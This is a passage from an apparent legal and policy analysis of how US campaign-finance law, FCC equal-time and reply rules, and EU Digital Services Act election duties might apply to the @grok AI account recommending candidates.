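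The commissioners dismissed the complaint 4-0 on 24 February 2025. NOTUS's *FEC Unanimously Dismisses Conservative Complaint Against NPR* describes the decision as affirming that NPR is a legitimate news organization. The lawyers' recommendation was more cautious, rating the matter a low priority and citing the "apparent applicability of the press exemption," according to the FEC's file. Commissioners who wrote separately argued, in a statement published by the FEC, that the Constitution protected NPR's reporting whatever the statute provided. They also observed that many outlets employ partisan hosts and endorse candidates.

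The Washington Post case is closer to a platform's situation because it involved paid promotion. Trump's 2024 campaign alleged that the newspaper had bought social media ads for articles critical of him to help Harris. The Post's lawyers called the claim "speculative and demonstrably false." The FEC dismissed the allegation 4-0, and its lawyers thought the newspaper appeared to be acting within its legitimate press function, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

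If SpaceX could show that @grok is part of the press, these cases would help it on almost every other question. One-sided opinions wouldn't disqualify it, and buying ads for its own commentary might not either. But the FEC had no reason to ask what makes something a press entity, because NPR and the Post had been news organizations for decades. Both dismissals also depended partly on how the FEC prioritized its cases, so they are weak precedents.

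### Foreign nationals

The ban on foreign spending is far stricter than the rules for domestic companies. Foreign nationals may not make contributions or independent expenditures of any amount in federal, state or local elections. The term "foreign national" covers foreign governments, companies organized or based abroad, and individuals who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents.

Suppose a social network based in Singapore has an AI account that posts "Vote for A" in a US Senate race. If the post counts as an independent expenditure, it is illegal, because federal law bans foreign nationals from making them. Merely praising A's record is much safer. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld the ban but interpreted it to cover only express advocacy, not discussion of issues. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment without an opinion.

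The FEC has let American subsidiaries of foreign companies take part in elections if they use money earned in the United States and only citizens or permanent residents make the decisions. Both conditions are hard for an AI account to meet. If the parent in Singapore trains the model, writes its standing instructions and pays for its computing, the subsidiary can't easily claim that citizens or permanent residents decided on the recommendation, or that money earned in the United States paid for it.

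Foreign nationals may not take part, even indirectly, in a corporation's decisions about election spending, and this rule can also affect an American company. An engineer on a work visa can tune Grok for general accuracy without making such a decision, but writing A's name into the system prompt very likely is one, even though SpaceX is a Texas corporation.

The press exemption may matter most here. The Economist, a British weekly, has endorsed candidates for US president for decades, and its editorials presumably count as press commentary rather than foreign spending. A foreign platform would want the same treatment for its AI account, but it would have to persuade the FEC that the account is more like The Economist than like a foreign company buying an ad. The FEC has good reason to be wary of that argument if a foreign government might control the platform.

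### Federal contractors

*Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026), an item on the investing site 24/7 Wall St., reports that Grok's maker has a contract with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, and that Grok now powers a government AI website. SpaceX has also long held launch contracts with NASA and the military.

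Federal contractors may not contribute to parties, committees or candidates in federal elections from the start of contract negotiations until the work ends. The statute that sets this ban does not mention independent expenditures. But the FEC's regulation adds the word "expenditure," and both texts cover payments to anyone "for any political purpose," so a critic could argue that paying for an endorsement breaks the rule.

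That reading probably wouldn't survive in court. *Citizens United* protects independent corporate spending, and courts have accepted much tighter limits on contributions than on independent speech. In *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit upheld the contractor ban, but the plaintiffs had challenged it only as applied to contributions. The government could still argue that contractors create a special risk of corruption, since endorsing the president's party might help a contractor win its next contract. Under current law, though, an independent @grok endorsement doesn't appear to violate the ban.

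The ban on contributions by federal contractors matters more for help to super PACs. An ordinary corporation may give a super PAC money, free advertising or free use of an AI model, but a federal contractor may not. If SpaceX gave a super PAC a month of promoted @grok posts, the gift could be illegal, even though the same gift from a company without government contracts would be lawful.

Corporate structure may decide such a case. The FEC once dismissed a complaint about Chevron's $2.5 million gift to a super PAC because the parent company made the gift and a subsidiary held the federal contracts. SpaceX holds federal contracts itself, so it can't use that defense. A subsidiary that runs X might be able to use it if the subsidiary has no federal contracts and gives from its own revenue.

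### Who can enforce these rules

For most of the period in which Grok could have influenced a federal election, the FEC could not have punished anyone for it. The Commission has six seats and needs four members to act. It has had fewer than four since 1 May 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and Trump dismissed Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat. Another Republican left later that year, leaving two members, both Democrats. The law remains in force, but without a quorum the Commission can't hold hearings, write rules or enforce the law, according to the Congressional Research Service.

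In July 2026, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, asked the FEC for help with AI chatbots before the midterms (CBS News, *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law*, 2026). They also sent the letter to the Justice Department and two other federal bodies (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026). The FEC's two remaining members could not have adopted a rule in response.

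By early December, the FEC was close to regaining a quorum. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Senate Rules Committee had approved two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, along party lines. The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). Confirming both would give the FEC exactly four members, two Democrats and two Republicans. Enforcement requires four votes, so all four would have to agree to every case.

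They would inherit more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them nearing the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Many experienced staff have also left. The agency could seek penalties over a post from the 2026 campaign until late 2031, but a dispute over a few hundred dollars of computing would probably not be a priority.

The Justice Department can bring criminal cases without the FEC, but it must prove a knowing and willful violation, and the main criminal penalties apply only to violations involving at least $2,000 in a calendar year. If each reply costs a cent, reaching that threshold would take 200,000 replies. Prosecutors would also need evidence that somebody at the company knew the conduct was illegal. A secret edit to the prompt might provide that evidence, but an endorsement that nobody at the company directed wouldn't.

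Private groups have a slower route through the courts. Anyone who files a complaint can sue the FEC for dismissing it unlawfully, or for failing to act within 120 days. If a judge rules against the FEC and it doesn't comply within 30 days, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly. This route is more important now that the FEC has lost its quorum, because without one it can't authorize lawyers to defend itself, as the FEC (2026) told a court in April.

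Activists are suing over the NPR dismissal in a case filed in June 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lacy v. Federal Election Commission*. They want the FEC to regulate NPR as a political committee, according to the FEC's summary. A 2018 D.C. Circuit ruling is a serious obstacle. The court held that courts can't review a dismissal that rests on the FEC's discretion over which cases to pursue, and the lawyers' recommendation on NPR invoked that discretion. The ruling could also block a suit over @grok if a restored Commission dismissed the complaint as a low priority.

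State and local agencies don't need the FEC's permission to act, and their rules differ widely. When Grok recommended Spanberger in 2025, Virginia let corporations give candidates for governor any amount, so even a coordinated endorsement would have raised only a disclosure question. New York City, where Grok recommended Mamdani, bars corporate contributions to city candidates. Seattle goes further by barring a corporation from spending on city elections, even independently, if one foreign investor owns at least 1% of it or foreign investors together own at least 5%. A publicly traded company, as SpaceX now is, could easily exceed those limits. An @grok post urging people to vote for a Seattle mayoral candidate might then be illegal even if the same post about a US Senate candidate was legal.

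## Equal time and the right of reply

Campaign-finance law regulates what a company spends on an endorsement, but it doesn't give the other candidates a chance to answer. US broadcasting law has dealt with that problem since the 1920s. Its best-known rule, usually called equal time, wouldn't help candidates if a television station endorsed their rival. A less familiar rule, which lasted until 2000, was written to let them reply.

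### What equal time covers

Under Section 315 of the Communications Act, a broadcast station that lets a candidate "use" its facilities must offer an equal opportunity to the other candidates for the same office, who have a week to ask for it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters and is separate from the FEC, enforces the rule. The FCC (2026) explained to television stations that they must give rivals comparable time and placement rather than identical airtime. A station that gave A ten free minutes in the evening couldn't offer B ten minutes before dawn, because the potential audiences must be comparable.

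A use is an appearance by the candidate, in voice or picture, and it doesn't have to be political. Kamala Harris made a cameo on the comedy show *Saturday Night Live* just before the 2024 election, and Brendan Carr, now the FCC's chairman, accused NBC of breaking the law. Terry and Ugland (2026) write in *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* that NBC committed no violation because it gave Donald Trump equal time. In 1959, Congress added exceptions for newscasts, news interviews, live coverage of news events, and documentaries in which the candidate's appearance is incidental.

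Suppose a station manager says "Vote for A" on air. Candidate A hasn't appeared, so there is no "use" of the station, and A's opponent B can't demand equal time. Showing a flattering picture of A might change that, but the manager's opinion alone doesn't. The same words from an AI account would not be a use either, even if X were a television station.

X is not a broadcaster. The FCC's guidance states that the regulations don't apply to cable channels "or other forms of distribution." SpaceX holds FCC licenses for its Starlink satellites, which carry customers' internet traffic, but those licenses don't make X a broadcaster. So when Musk talked with Trump on X for two hours in 2024, Harris had no right to equal time.

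### The 2026 dispute over talk shows

Broadcasters had long assumed that talk-show interviews fell under the equal-time rule's exception for news interviews. In 2006 FCC staff exempted the interview portion of *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno* after Arnold Schwarzenegger appeared while running for reelection as governor of California. Stations relied on that reasoning for nearly two decades, according to Elias Law Group, a firm that represents Democratic campaigns.

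On 21 January 2026 the FCC's staff told stations that the Leno decision covered only Leno's program. The staff said they had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify for the equal-time exemption, and that a program with partisan motives would not. Broadcast Law Blog described this as a change to an interpretation that had been common for thirty years.

Supporters of the change could point to an imbalance. The Media Research Center, the parent of the group that publicized Grok's ballot answers, counted 31 Democrats and no Republican elected officials on late-night shows in the second half of 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions*. The guidance addressed television, but in *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026), lawyers at the firm Wiley thought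 its reasoning would also apply to radio, where many of the best-known hosts are conservatives.

Some interviews then moved to the internet. Stephen Colbert said CBS had told him not to air one with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, and the interview ran on YouTube instead. CBS denied giving such an order, according to TV Technology's *ABC Accuses FCC of Threatening to ‘Chill Critical Protected Speech’*. ABC's Jimmy Kimmel also interviewed Talarico for YouTube rather than for broadcast, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). The equal-time rule doesn't apply online, so neither program had to offer time to Talarico's opponents, and X didn't have to offer Talarico any when Musk used it to urge votes for Ken Paxton.

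The main test case is *The View*, an ABC talk show whose hosts often criticize Trump. In March the FCC's staff directed ABC to seek a ruling on whether the show was exempt, although they had exempted it in 2002. The Future of Free Speech (2026), in a joint comment with other civil liberties groups, argued that the old ruling still stood and that an exempt program needs no formal declaration. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP, 2026) said that the exemption defers to a broadcaster's good-faith news judgment.

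ABC filed its petition in May and suggested that Section 315 might not survive First Amendment review today. The FCC (2026) invited comments on that question too, so a dispute about one talk show could decide whether the equal-time rule stands. Noveck (2026) reported in *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* that the public had sent more than 77,000 comments by July. In its *Reply Comments*, ABC objected to giving up airtime to "guests they never chose to feature." The FCC does not appear to have ruled on the petition.

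Meanwhile, Tani (2026) reported in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* that the show had cut its bookings of candidates. NPR found that it stopped hosting them altogether in the months before the fall elections, a result contrary to the rule's purpose of getting more candidates on the air.

The FCC had also opened an early review of the licenses of ABC's eight stations in April. Carr attributed the review to concerns about racial discrimination in diversity programs at Disney, ABC's parent. Disney sued in August, and on 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington blocked the review. "This is not a close case," she wrote, according to de Guzman (2026) in *‘Not a Close Case:’ Judge Strikes Down Trump Administration’s Targeting of ABC*. She found that the companies were likely to prove that the government was retaliating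 for coverage it disliked, according to Lindsay (2026) in *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*.

The injunction concerns retaliation and leaves open both the status of *The View* and the validity of Section 315. But it is relevant to any proposal for a regulator to police AI endorsements. SpaceX depends on FCC licenses for its satellite business, so an administration that disliked Grok's answers would have as much leverage over SpaceX as this one had over Disney.

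### When a station had to offer a reply

The FCC at first held that stations shouldn't endorse candidates. In the late 1930s, the Boston radio station WAAB broadcast editorials supporting candidates. Mayflower Broadcasting applied for WAAB's frequency, and the FCC considered the editorials in deciding whether to renew WAAB's license. In its 1941 *Mayflower* decision, the FCC declared that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate" and renewed the license only after noting that the station had given up editorials.

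The FCC reversed itself in a 1949 report on editorializing. Stations could now take sides, as long as their programming as a whole gave a fair hearing to opposing views. This requirement, which became known as the fairness doctrine, let stations choose who would present the other side and when.

In 1967 the FCC adopted a much more specific political editorial rule. A station that endorsed a candidate had to send every other qualified candidate for the office, within 24 hours, the date and time of the editorial, a script or tape, and an offer of a reasonable opportunity to respond on the station. If it opposed a candidate, it had to send the same to that candidate. If the editorial aired on election day or in the 72 hours before it, the station had to contact the candidates early enough for them to prepare and air a response.

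Unlike equal time, this rule applied whether or not a candidate had appeared on air. It would have covered an AI presenter that read out its station's endorsement. An unplanned answer like @grok's would have been harder to classify, because the rule applied to a licensee's own editorials and the answer might not have reflected the opinion of anyone at the station.

The FCC stopped enforcing the fairness doctrine in 1987, after concluding that it discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects. The political editorial rule survived for another thirteen years, mostly because the commissioners couldn't agree on what to do with it. The Radio-Television News Directors Association (RTNDA), which had sought repeal since 1980, went to court, and in 1999 the D.C. Circuit told the FCC to justify the rule. In October 2000 the agency instead suspended the rule for 60 days, a period that included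 the presidential election, and asked for evidence of the effects. The court was unwilling to wait any longer and ordered immediate repeal in *RTNDA v. FCC* (2000).

The FCC lost because it had failed to defend the rule. The court did not hold the rule unconstitutional, and it left the FCC free to try again in a new proceeding. No later Commission has done so.

### Public stations may not endorse at all

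One federal restriction on broadcast endorsements remains. Under Section 399 of the Communications Act, no noncommercial educational station "may support or oppose any candidate for political office." The ban covers most public radio and television stations. It comes with the type of license and applies whether or not a station gets federal money, so Congress's 2025 decision to cut off funding for public broadcasting didn't lift it.

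Section 399 once also barred publicly funded stations from broadcasting editorials on any subject. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down the editorial ban 5–4. The plaintiffs had not challenged the ban on endorsing candidates, so the Court did not rule on it. In 2013, an appeals court upheld a related ban on paid political advertising on public stations.

Section 399 shows that Congress can keep a ban on endorsements in force for decades, but the reasons for that ban don't apply well to X. Congress set these stations apart for education, reserved frequencies for them and long helped fund them. It worried that politicians would use or punish them for partisan ends. The nearest equivalent is the version of Grok that powers a federal website. The government can surely insist that its own site not tell citizens whom to vote for, but buying that service doesn't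 entitle it to control what @grok posts on X.

### Is an AI account scarce?

The constitutional argument for reply rules comes from *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack by the conservative preacher Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, who had written a book critical of Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to answer, and the station refused. The Supreme Court heard his case together with a challenge to the political editorial rule and a similar rule on personal attacks, and ruled for the FCC on every issue without dissent.

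The Court reasoned that there are physically too few frequencies for everyone who wants to broadcast, and that if all of them transmitted at once, nobody would hear anything. The government therefore has to license a few broadcasters and exclude everyone else, so it may require the licensees to share that privilege. Otherwise, the justices feared, station owners could broadcast only their own views on "public issues, people and candidates."

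That fear applies quite well to a network with a partisan AI account, but the reasoning leading up to it does not. The government has not kept anyone off the internet to make room for X. B can open a free account and post a reply directly under @grok's endorsement of A. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court refused to treat the internet as a scarce medium.

The scarce resource is Grok's position on X. The app has a button for Grok, users habitually tag it, and its maker belongs to the same corporate group as the network. Outsiders can offer something similar, as Perplexity does by answering questions there, but they don't get the button and can operate only as long as X lets them. B's campaign could build its own bot, but it couldn't make that bot the one that voters ask.

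This is a serious advantage held by a private company, and courts have allowed regulation of a private bottleneck at least once. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, decided in two stages in 1994 and 1997, the Supreme Court upheld a law that made cable companies carry local stations. A cable company controlled the wire into the home and could cut off a competing channel. X controls its own network just as completely, but its users can switch to another site in seconds, which cable subscribers in 1994 could not do.

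There is a second difference, and I think it matters more for the design of a rule.

Cable companies had to carry local stations regardless of what they showed on their other channels. A reply rule would apply only after @grok endorsed a candidate, so the network's duty would depend on what its account had said. The Court pointed to that distinction when it explained why cable companies could not rely on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the leading case against rights of reply.

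### Editorial freedom without an editor

In 1972 the Miami Herald published editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida legislature. A 1913 state law entitled a candidate attacked by a newspaper to a free reply, as prominent as the attack and up to the same length. The Herald refused to print one, and in 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law. The justices considered at length the argument that most cities now had a single newspaper and that critics had no realistic way to start another, but they held that this did not justify telling a newspaper what to print. A social network's dominance presumably would not justify telling the network what to publish either.

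The Court relied partly on the cost of printing a reply, which takes up paper, ink and space that the editors could have used for something else. This hardly applies to X, where another short post costs almost nothing and displaces very little. But the Court added that the law would fail even if replies were free, because it interfered with the editors' choice of what to publish.

That choice is harder to identify when no editor saw the @grok reply. But the network still decides what else appears on its pages, and under *Moody* that kind of selection is expression. The company could therefore object to carrying B's statement without claiming to have endorsed A.

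The Court also worried that editors would avoid controversy to escape having to print replies. An AI company could do this far more easily than a newspaper, by adding one line to the system prompt barring the account from naming candidates. A court would probably see this as the same deterrent effect that the justices objected to in *Tornillo*, though critics of AI endorsements might welcome it. The empty guest chairs at *The View* would be good evidence of that effect.

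*League of Women Voters* adds that even broadcasters' opinions on public affairs have strong protection. The government needed a substantial interest and a narrow restriction, and the Court thought a disclaimer could have addressed the fear that listeners would mistake a station's views for the government's. The Court acknowledged criticism of the scarcity theory but left the theory in place pending a signal from Congress or the FCC that technology had made it outdated. Justice Clarence Thomas has since questioned *Red Lion*. If ABC's challenge to Section 315 reaches the Supreme Court, the theory could stop applying even to television.

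### A reply rule for @grok

A deliberate endorsement is the easy case, because the old political editorial rule would need few changes to cover it. If the company pinned a "Vote for A" post to the account's profile, it could notify candidate B within a day, send a link to the post and attach B's answer beneath it.

Replies to individual voters are much harder to handle, and the first difficulty is finding them. At @grok's usual response rate, the company would have had to check about 4.4 million replies in the last week of August 2025. Software could do the checking, but a program that wrongly flagged one reply in a thousand would send about 4,400 mistaken notices a week. It would also have to classify replies such as "given your stated views, A fits best" as endorsements or not, and a regulator would have to review those classifications.

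The old rule's deadlines are also hard to apply to an AI account. Stations had 24 hours to notify rival candidates, but @grok posts its replies in threads that most readers have already left. In the last 72 hours of a campaign, a station had to warn the rivals before it broadcast an editorial, and an AI account can't warn them about an answer before someone asks the question.

Both problems would be smaller if candidates filed their statements beforehand. Washington and Oregon already print candidates' own statements in the pamphlets they send to voters. A network could collect a short statement from everyone on the ballot and automatically attach candidate B's whenever @grok recommended candidate A. The network would not need to notify anyone, and a mistaken match would do little harm except show a reader an extra paragraph.

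Attaching the statement when the endorsement is posted also gets it to the same readers, whereas a broadcast station could only offer B a time slot with a similar audience. If X added the statement later, it would need to alert people who had already seen the endorsement. It does something like this with Community Notes, the corrections that users write for one another's posts, by notifying people who liked or shared a post before the note appeared. Neither approach would cover screenshots, which are how Grok's best-known recommendations spread.

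Suppose @grok recommends A in 10,000 replies, each with the average 147 views, for a total of 1.47 million views. In a two-candidate race, B's statement simply appears 10,000 times. The arrangement also works when the account contradicts itself. If 6,000 replies favor A and 4,000 favor B, each candidate answers the replies that favored the other. Canceling one set against the other would require fewer statements, but because different voters read each set, some would see an endorsement without the other candidate's answer.

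In a primary with twelve candidates, each recommendation of A would entitle eleven rivals to answer. At 280 characters each, their statements would add 3,080 characters to a reply that usually has fewer than 450, and hardly anyone would read them. The network could instead show one rival at a time, chosen at random, which would give each about 134,000 of the 1.47 million views. But most replies get far fewer views than the average, so on a typical reply each rival would reach one or two people at most. A link to all twelve statements would be more sensible, although few readers would follow it.

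Even a perfectly delivered reply from B would not be an equal answer, because readers know that B wants to win but may take @grok for a disinterested judge. The closest match would be @grok's own best case for B, in the same tone and with the same sources. A rule that demanded this would require the company's model to write the case for B, which goes further than requiring the company to carry B's own words.

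### Would it survive in court?

A reply rule could work technically if candidates' statements were kept on file and the account used a link for crowded races. A law requiring replies would probably fail in court, however, because it would be triggered by what the account had said and would force the network to carry political messages it had not chosen. The scarcity argument used to justify such rules in broadcasting would not apply.

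The company could win without proving that X is a newspaper. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), California had ordered a gas and electric utility to include a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. The Supreme Court ruled for the utility even though it was a monopoly. According to the main opinion, the order favored the utility's opponents and might push it to stay silent, much as the Florida law did to the Herald.

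A state's best response would be that *Tornillo* protects speakers, and that a recommendation nobody chose has no speaker to deter. That argument might persuade a judge who shared the doubts expressed in *Garcia*. But the state would still be ordering X to publish B's statement, which is certainly speech.

A rule that didn't depend on endorsements would be more likely to survive in court. Congress could require a large network to let competing AI models answer tagged questions on the same terms as its own, whatever any of them said about candidates. That would resemble the cable law in *Turner* more than the Florida law in *Tornillo*, although the company would still argue that choosing which models appear on X is its own expression. Voters could then ask two models instead of one, and might often get opposite answers if the models differed in public as they did in Convovo's test.

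The network could also attach candidates' statements voluntarily, which would raise no First Amendment problem. X's Vote.gov notice in 2024 was a modest step of this kind.

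## European duties on election risk, political advertising and AI

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on the duties of online platforms, requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services pose to elections. Newer EU laws on political advertising and AI also deal with elections, but their strictest rules probably don't apply to an ordinary @grok reply. EU law gives candidate B no right to answer when @grok endorses candidate A.

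### What the DSA asks of very large platforms

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and enforces the duties. X qualifies, with more than 94 million monthly EU users according to its own risk report (X, 2025). The report names X Internet Unlimited Company as the provider of the service in the EU, so the Commission knows which company must meet these duties, whichever SpaceX subsidiary runs the @grok account.

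Article 34 of the DSA, officially *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires these companies to assess "systemic risks." These are society-wide harms that stem from a service's design, its related systems or the way people use it. One of the four groups of risks listed in the article covers negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security. Companies must assess the risks at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

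Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks the company has found. Independent auditors check compliance every year. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings national regulators together, explains that companies must publish their assessments, including any they made before launching a new feature. Approved researchers can obtain platform data to study systemic risks. A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

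The risk duties apply only to designated platforms and search engines, so it matters how a voter reaches Grok. A public @grok reply is a post on X, and a private chat inside the X app is a feature X offers its users. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. Queries that programmers send through the developer interface are much less closely connected to the platform.

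### Lawful words and risky design

Under the DSA, content is illegal only if some other EU or national law forbids it. "Vote for A" is ordinary political speech, so X would rarely have to remove it as illegal. But timing can matter. French law, for example, bans online electioneering on election day and the day before, so an @grok endorsement posted then could be illegal.

For the rest of a campaign, the duty concerns how X designs the account and what effects the account has. Commission officials drew a similar distinction before Germany's election, when Musk hosted a livestream on X in January 2025 with Alice Weidel, a leader of the far-right party AfD. They said the DSA did not forbid the conversation, but X still had to consider whether its systems gave the stream an unfair boost.

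The European Commission has since objected to the design of TikTok's feed. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, from November 2026, concerns the "rabbit hole" effect, in which a feed keeps showing someone more of the same. This can happen even when every video is lawful. The finding is preliminary, and TikTok can still contest it.

### The 2024 election guidelines

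The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (April 2024) explain how Article 35 applies to elections. They recommend measures but don't impose them, and the list isn't exhaustive. The Commission does not appear to have updated the guidelines, which still describe the AI Act as a forthcoming law and were published eleven months before X let users put public questions to @grok. The European Board for Digital Services' *DSA Elections Toolkit for Digital Services Coordinators* builds on them and gives national regulators a practical handbook.

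The guidelines treat generative AI mainly as a tool that people might abuse to deceive voters. They discuss fake images of politicians and facts invented by chatbots, but not a platform's own model telling people whom to vote for. The passage on services that can create AI content still fits this case because it covers "deceptive, biased, false or misleading" material. The parallel passage on services that spread such content leaves out "biased." X and its sister company both create and spread AI content through @grok, so the recommendations on bias would apply when the model writes the reply.

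Under another passage, platforms should show during elections that their content moderation does not affect "the equality of candidates" or disproportionately favor certain voices. An @grok reply isn't content moderation, but if X should show that it isn't favoring a candidate when it removes other people's posts, there is at least as much reason to ask about favoritism when its own model recommends a candidate.

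### How to assess an AI account

A useful assessment would treat @grok as a system that produces thousands of answers. If @grok named a party in 20,000 replies during a country's parliamentary election campaign, those replies would get 2.94 million views at the average of 147 per reply that Mei and colleagues measured in 2025. If X's feed pushed a single reply to a million views, it would get as many views as about 6,800 average replies. X would also need to know how many different people saw the replies and how many of them could vote in that country, and outsiders can't easily find out either number.

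X admits in its 2025 report that its feed can unintentionally increase the reach of some sources and reduce that of others, and that posts stay eligible for the feed until X's systems flag a violation. An endorsement by @grok doesn't seem to break X's rules, so it would remain eligible. X could check for favoritism by comparing the spread of replies that name A with the spread of similar replies that name B. It could also leave @grok's endorsements out of some users' feeds and compare the results. The guidelines recommend such A/B tests to judge whether a safeguard works.

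This check became more important when X announced that it would base its feed on Grok, because the company's AI could then both write an endorsement and affect how many people see it. Nobody has shown that the feed favors @grok's posts, but X is best placed to find out.

Errors are easier to measure. Testers can compare what @grok says about polling dates and candidates with official records, and check how well it matches parties to voters who state their views. Suppose ten parties are standing and testers write 100 imaginary voters to fit each one. An accurate account would recommend each party 100 times. If @grok concentrated its recommendations as heavily as the chatbots in the Dutch test, two parties would together get 560 of the 1,000 recommendations instead of 200.

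One-sidedness is a separate problem, and it is clearest when a voter states no views. No party is then the correct answer, so the account shouldn't consistently prefer one. Naming each of ten parties a tenth of the time wouldn't solve this, because each voter would in effect get a randomly chosen recommendation. It is more defensible to compare the parties or ask the voter what matters to them.

### From a label to a refusal

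X could reduce these risks in several ways, and the stronger measures also block more speech:

| Measure | What it would reduce | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that AI wrote the reply and may be wrong | Misplaced trust | The recommendation itself |
| Visible sources and a link to the electoral authority | Factual errors | A slanted choice of sources |
| Keeping recommendations out of the feed | Reach | Views in the thread and screenshots |
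| Comparing the parties without choosing one | One-sided advice | Slant in which issues the reply covers |
| Refusing to recommend anyone during campaigns | Most recommendations | Workaround prompts, and voters with less help |

The guidelines directly support warnings about errors, visible sources and links to official information. They advise limiting amplification in the feed only for deceptive, false or misleading AI content, and a sincere "Vote for A" may not be any of those. X could still limit the endorsement's spread as a proportionate alternative to refusing the question.

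If X refused to give voting advice only during campaigns, it would have to decide when to start. The European Commission recommends that election measures begin one to six months before an electoral period and continue for at least a month afterward. X counted eleven national elections in the EU in a single year, and regional and local votes would add many more. If X turned off all voting advice across the EU whenever one country was in a campaign, the advice might almost never be available. X could instead refuse only questions about that country's election, wherever the user lives, since people in other countries can read a public reply anyway.

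Refusals also have to be consistent. A model that usually refuses can still favor one party, as Gemini 3 Flash did, so X would need to check both how often its model refuses and which candidates it endorses when it doesn't.

The guidelines also encourage platforms to build tools that let researchers find and study AI-generated content. A searchable archive of every public reply in which @grok names a candidate would provide the missing evidence on how often the account names candidates and whom it favors, without blocking any speech.

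### What X has said about Grok

X had good reason to study these risks in 2025. Its report covers July 2024 to June 2025, when X opened @grok to public questions and the account brought up "white genocide" in unrelated replies. X had used Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Yet Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentions or assesses Grok as a risk.

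The 2025 report discusses generative AI mostly as something users might bring to the platform. X wrote that wider use of AI made illegal content more likely and that its rules apply to a post whether or not AI created it.

For each risk, X estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be without safeguards, then rates its safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. For elections, it rated the likelihood of harm as possible, the severity as high, and the risk as medium both before and after safeguards. The remaining risk had fallen since the previous year, which X credited to better safeguards and a more refined evaluation. X also considered that year's elections less risky than the 2024 European Parliament election.

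Those safeguards would do little about an endorsement. X's Civic Integrity policy covers misleading information about how to vote, voter suppression, intimidation and false claims of affiliation, and "Vote for A" is none of these. Community Notes can correct a false reason for choosing A, but not an opinion. X also reasoned that added context can remedy misleading information, but context doesn't help once a voter has followed bad advice and cast a ballot.

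X's focus on outsiders is typical. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), working with Liberties, a civil liberties group, reviewed the risk reports that platforms published in November 2025. It found that platforms still blamed threats to elections on outside actors and largely ignored risks from their own structure. The full study, *From First to Second Iteration*, uses the distinction between these two kinds of risk as one of its four benchmarks. An AI account makes the omission harder to defend, because the risk can arise without any misuse, when a voter asks an ordinary question and the company's own product answers it.

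X's fourth report should cover the year to June 2026, but it was apparently not yet public in December 2026, when Vergnolle still counted only three. Meta, which the Commission designated on the same day as X, had completed four by then. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam ads, indicates what regulators expect. The Commission objected that Meta had not properly assessed the ads' probability and severity, had neglected specific tactics that scammers use, and had failed to learn from earlier years. By that standard, a few general remarks about AI-generated content would not be an adequate assessment of @grok.

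### The Commission's cases against X

The Commission has been investigating X since 2023, but none of the cases it has announced concerns an AI account that recommends candidates.

The first case began on 18 December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). It originally covered a broad range of issues, including X's policies for reducing risks to elections, but the part that led to a fine was much narrower. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in what *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes as the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, that its ad archive was inadequate, and that it had not given researchers proper access to public data. None of these findings depended on what a post said about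 a candidate.

The finding on researchers' access to data could still help people study @grok. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop prohibiting them from collecting it automatically. The European Board for Digital Services considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it anyway on 16 July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out. If the plan works, from early 2027 researchers could count how often @grok names a candidate in public.

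The second case is about Grok itself, but not about politics. It followed an outcry after users had Grok produce sexualized images of real people, including children. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), published by the European Commission on 26 January, lists illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being as risks, but not elections. CREATe, a research center at the University of Glasgow, thought the images probably fell into several of Article 34's risk groups, whereas a lawful endorsement would mainly raise the election risk.

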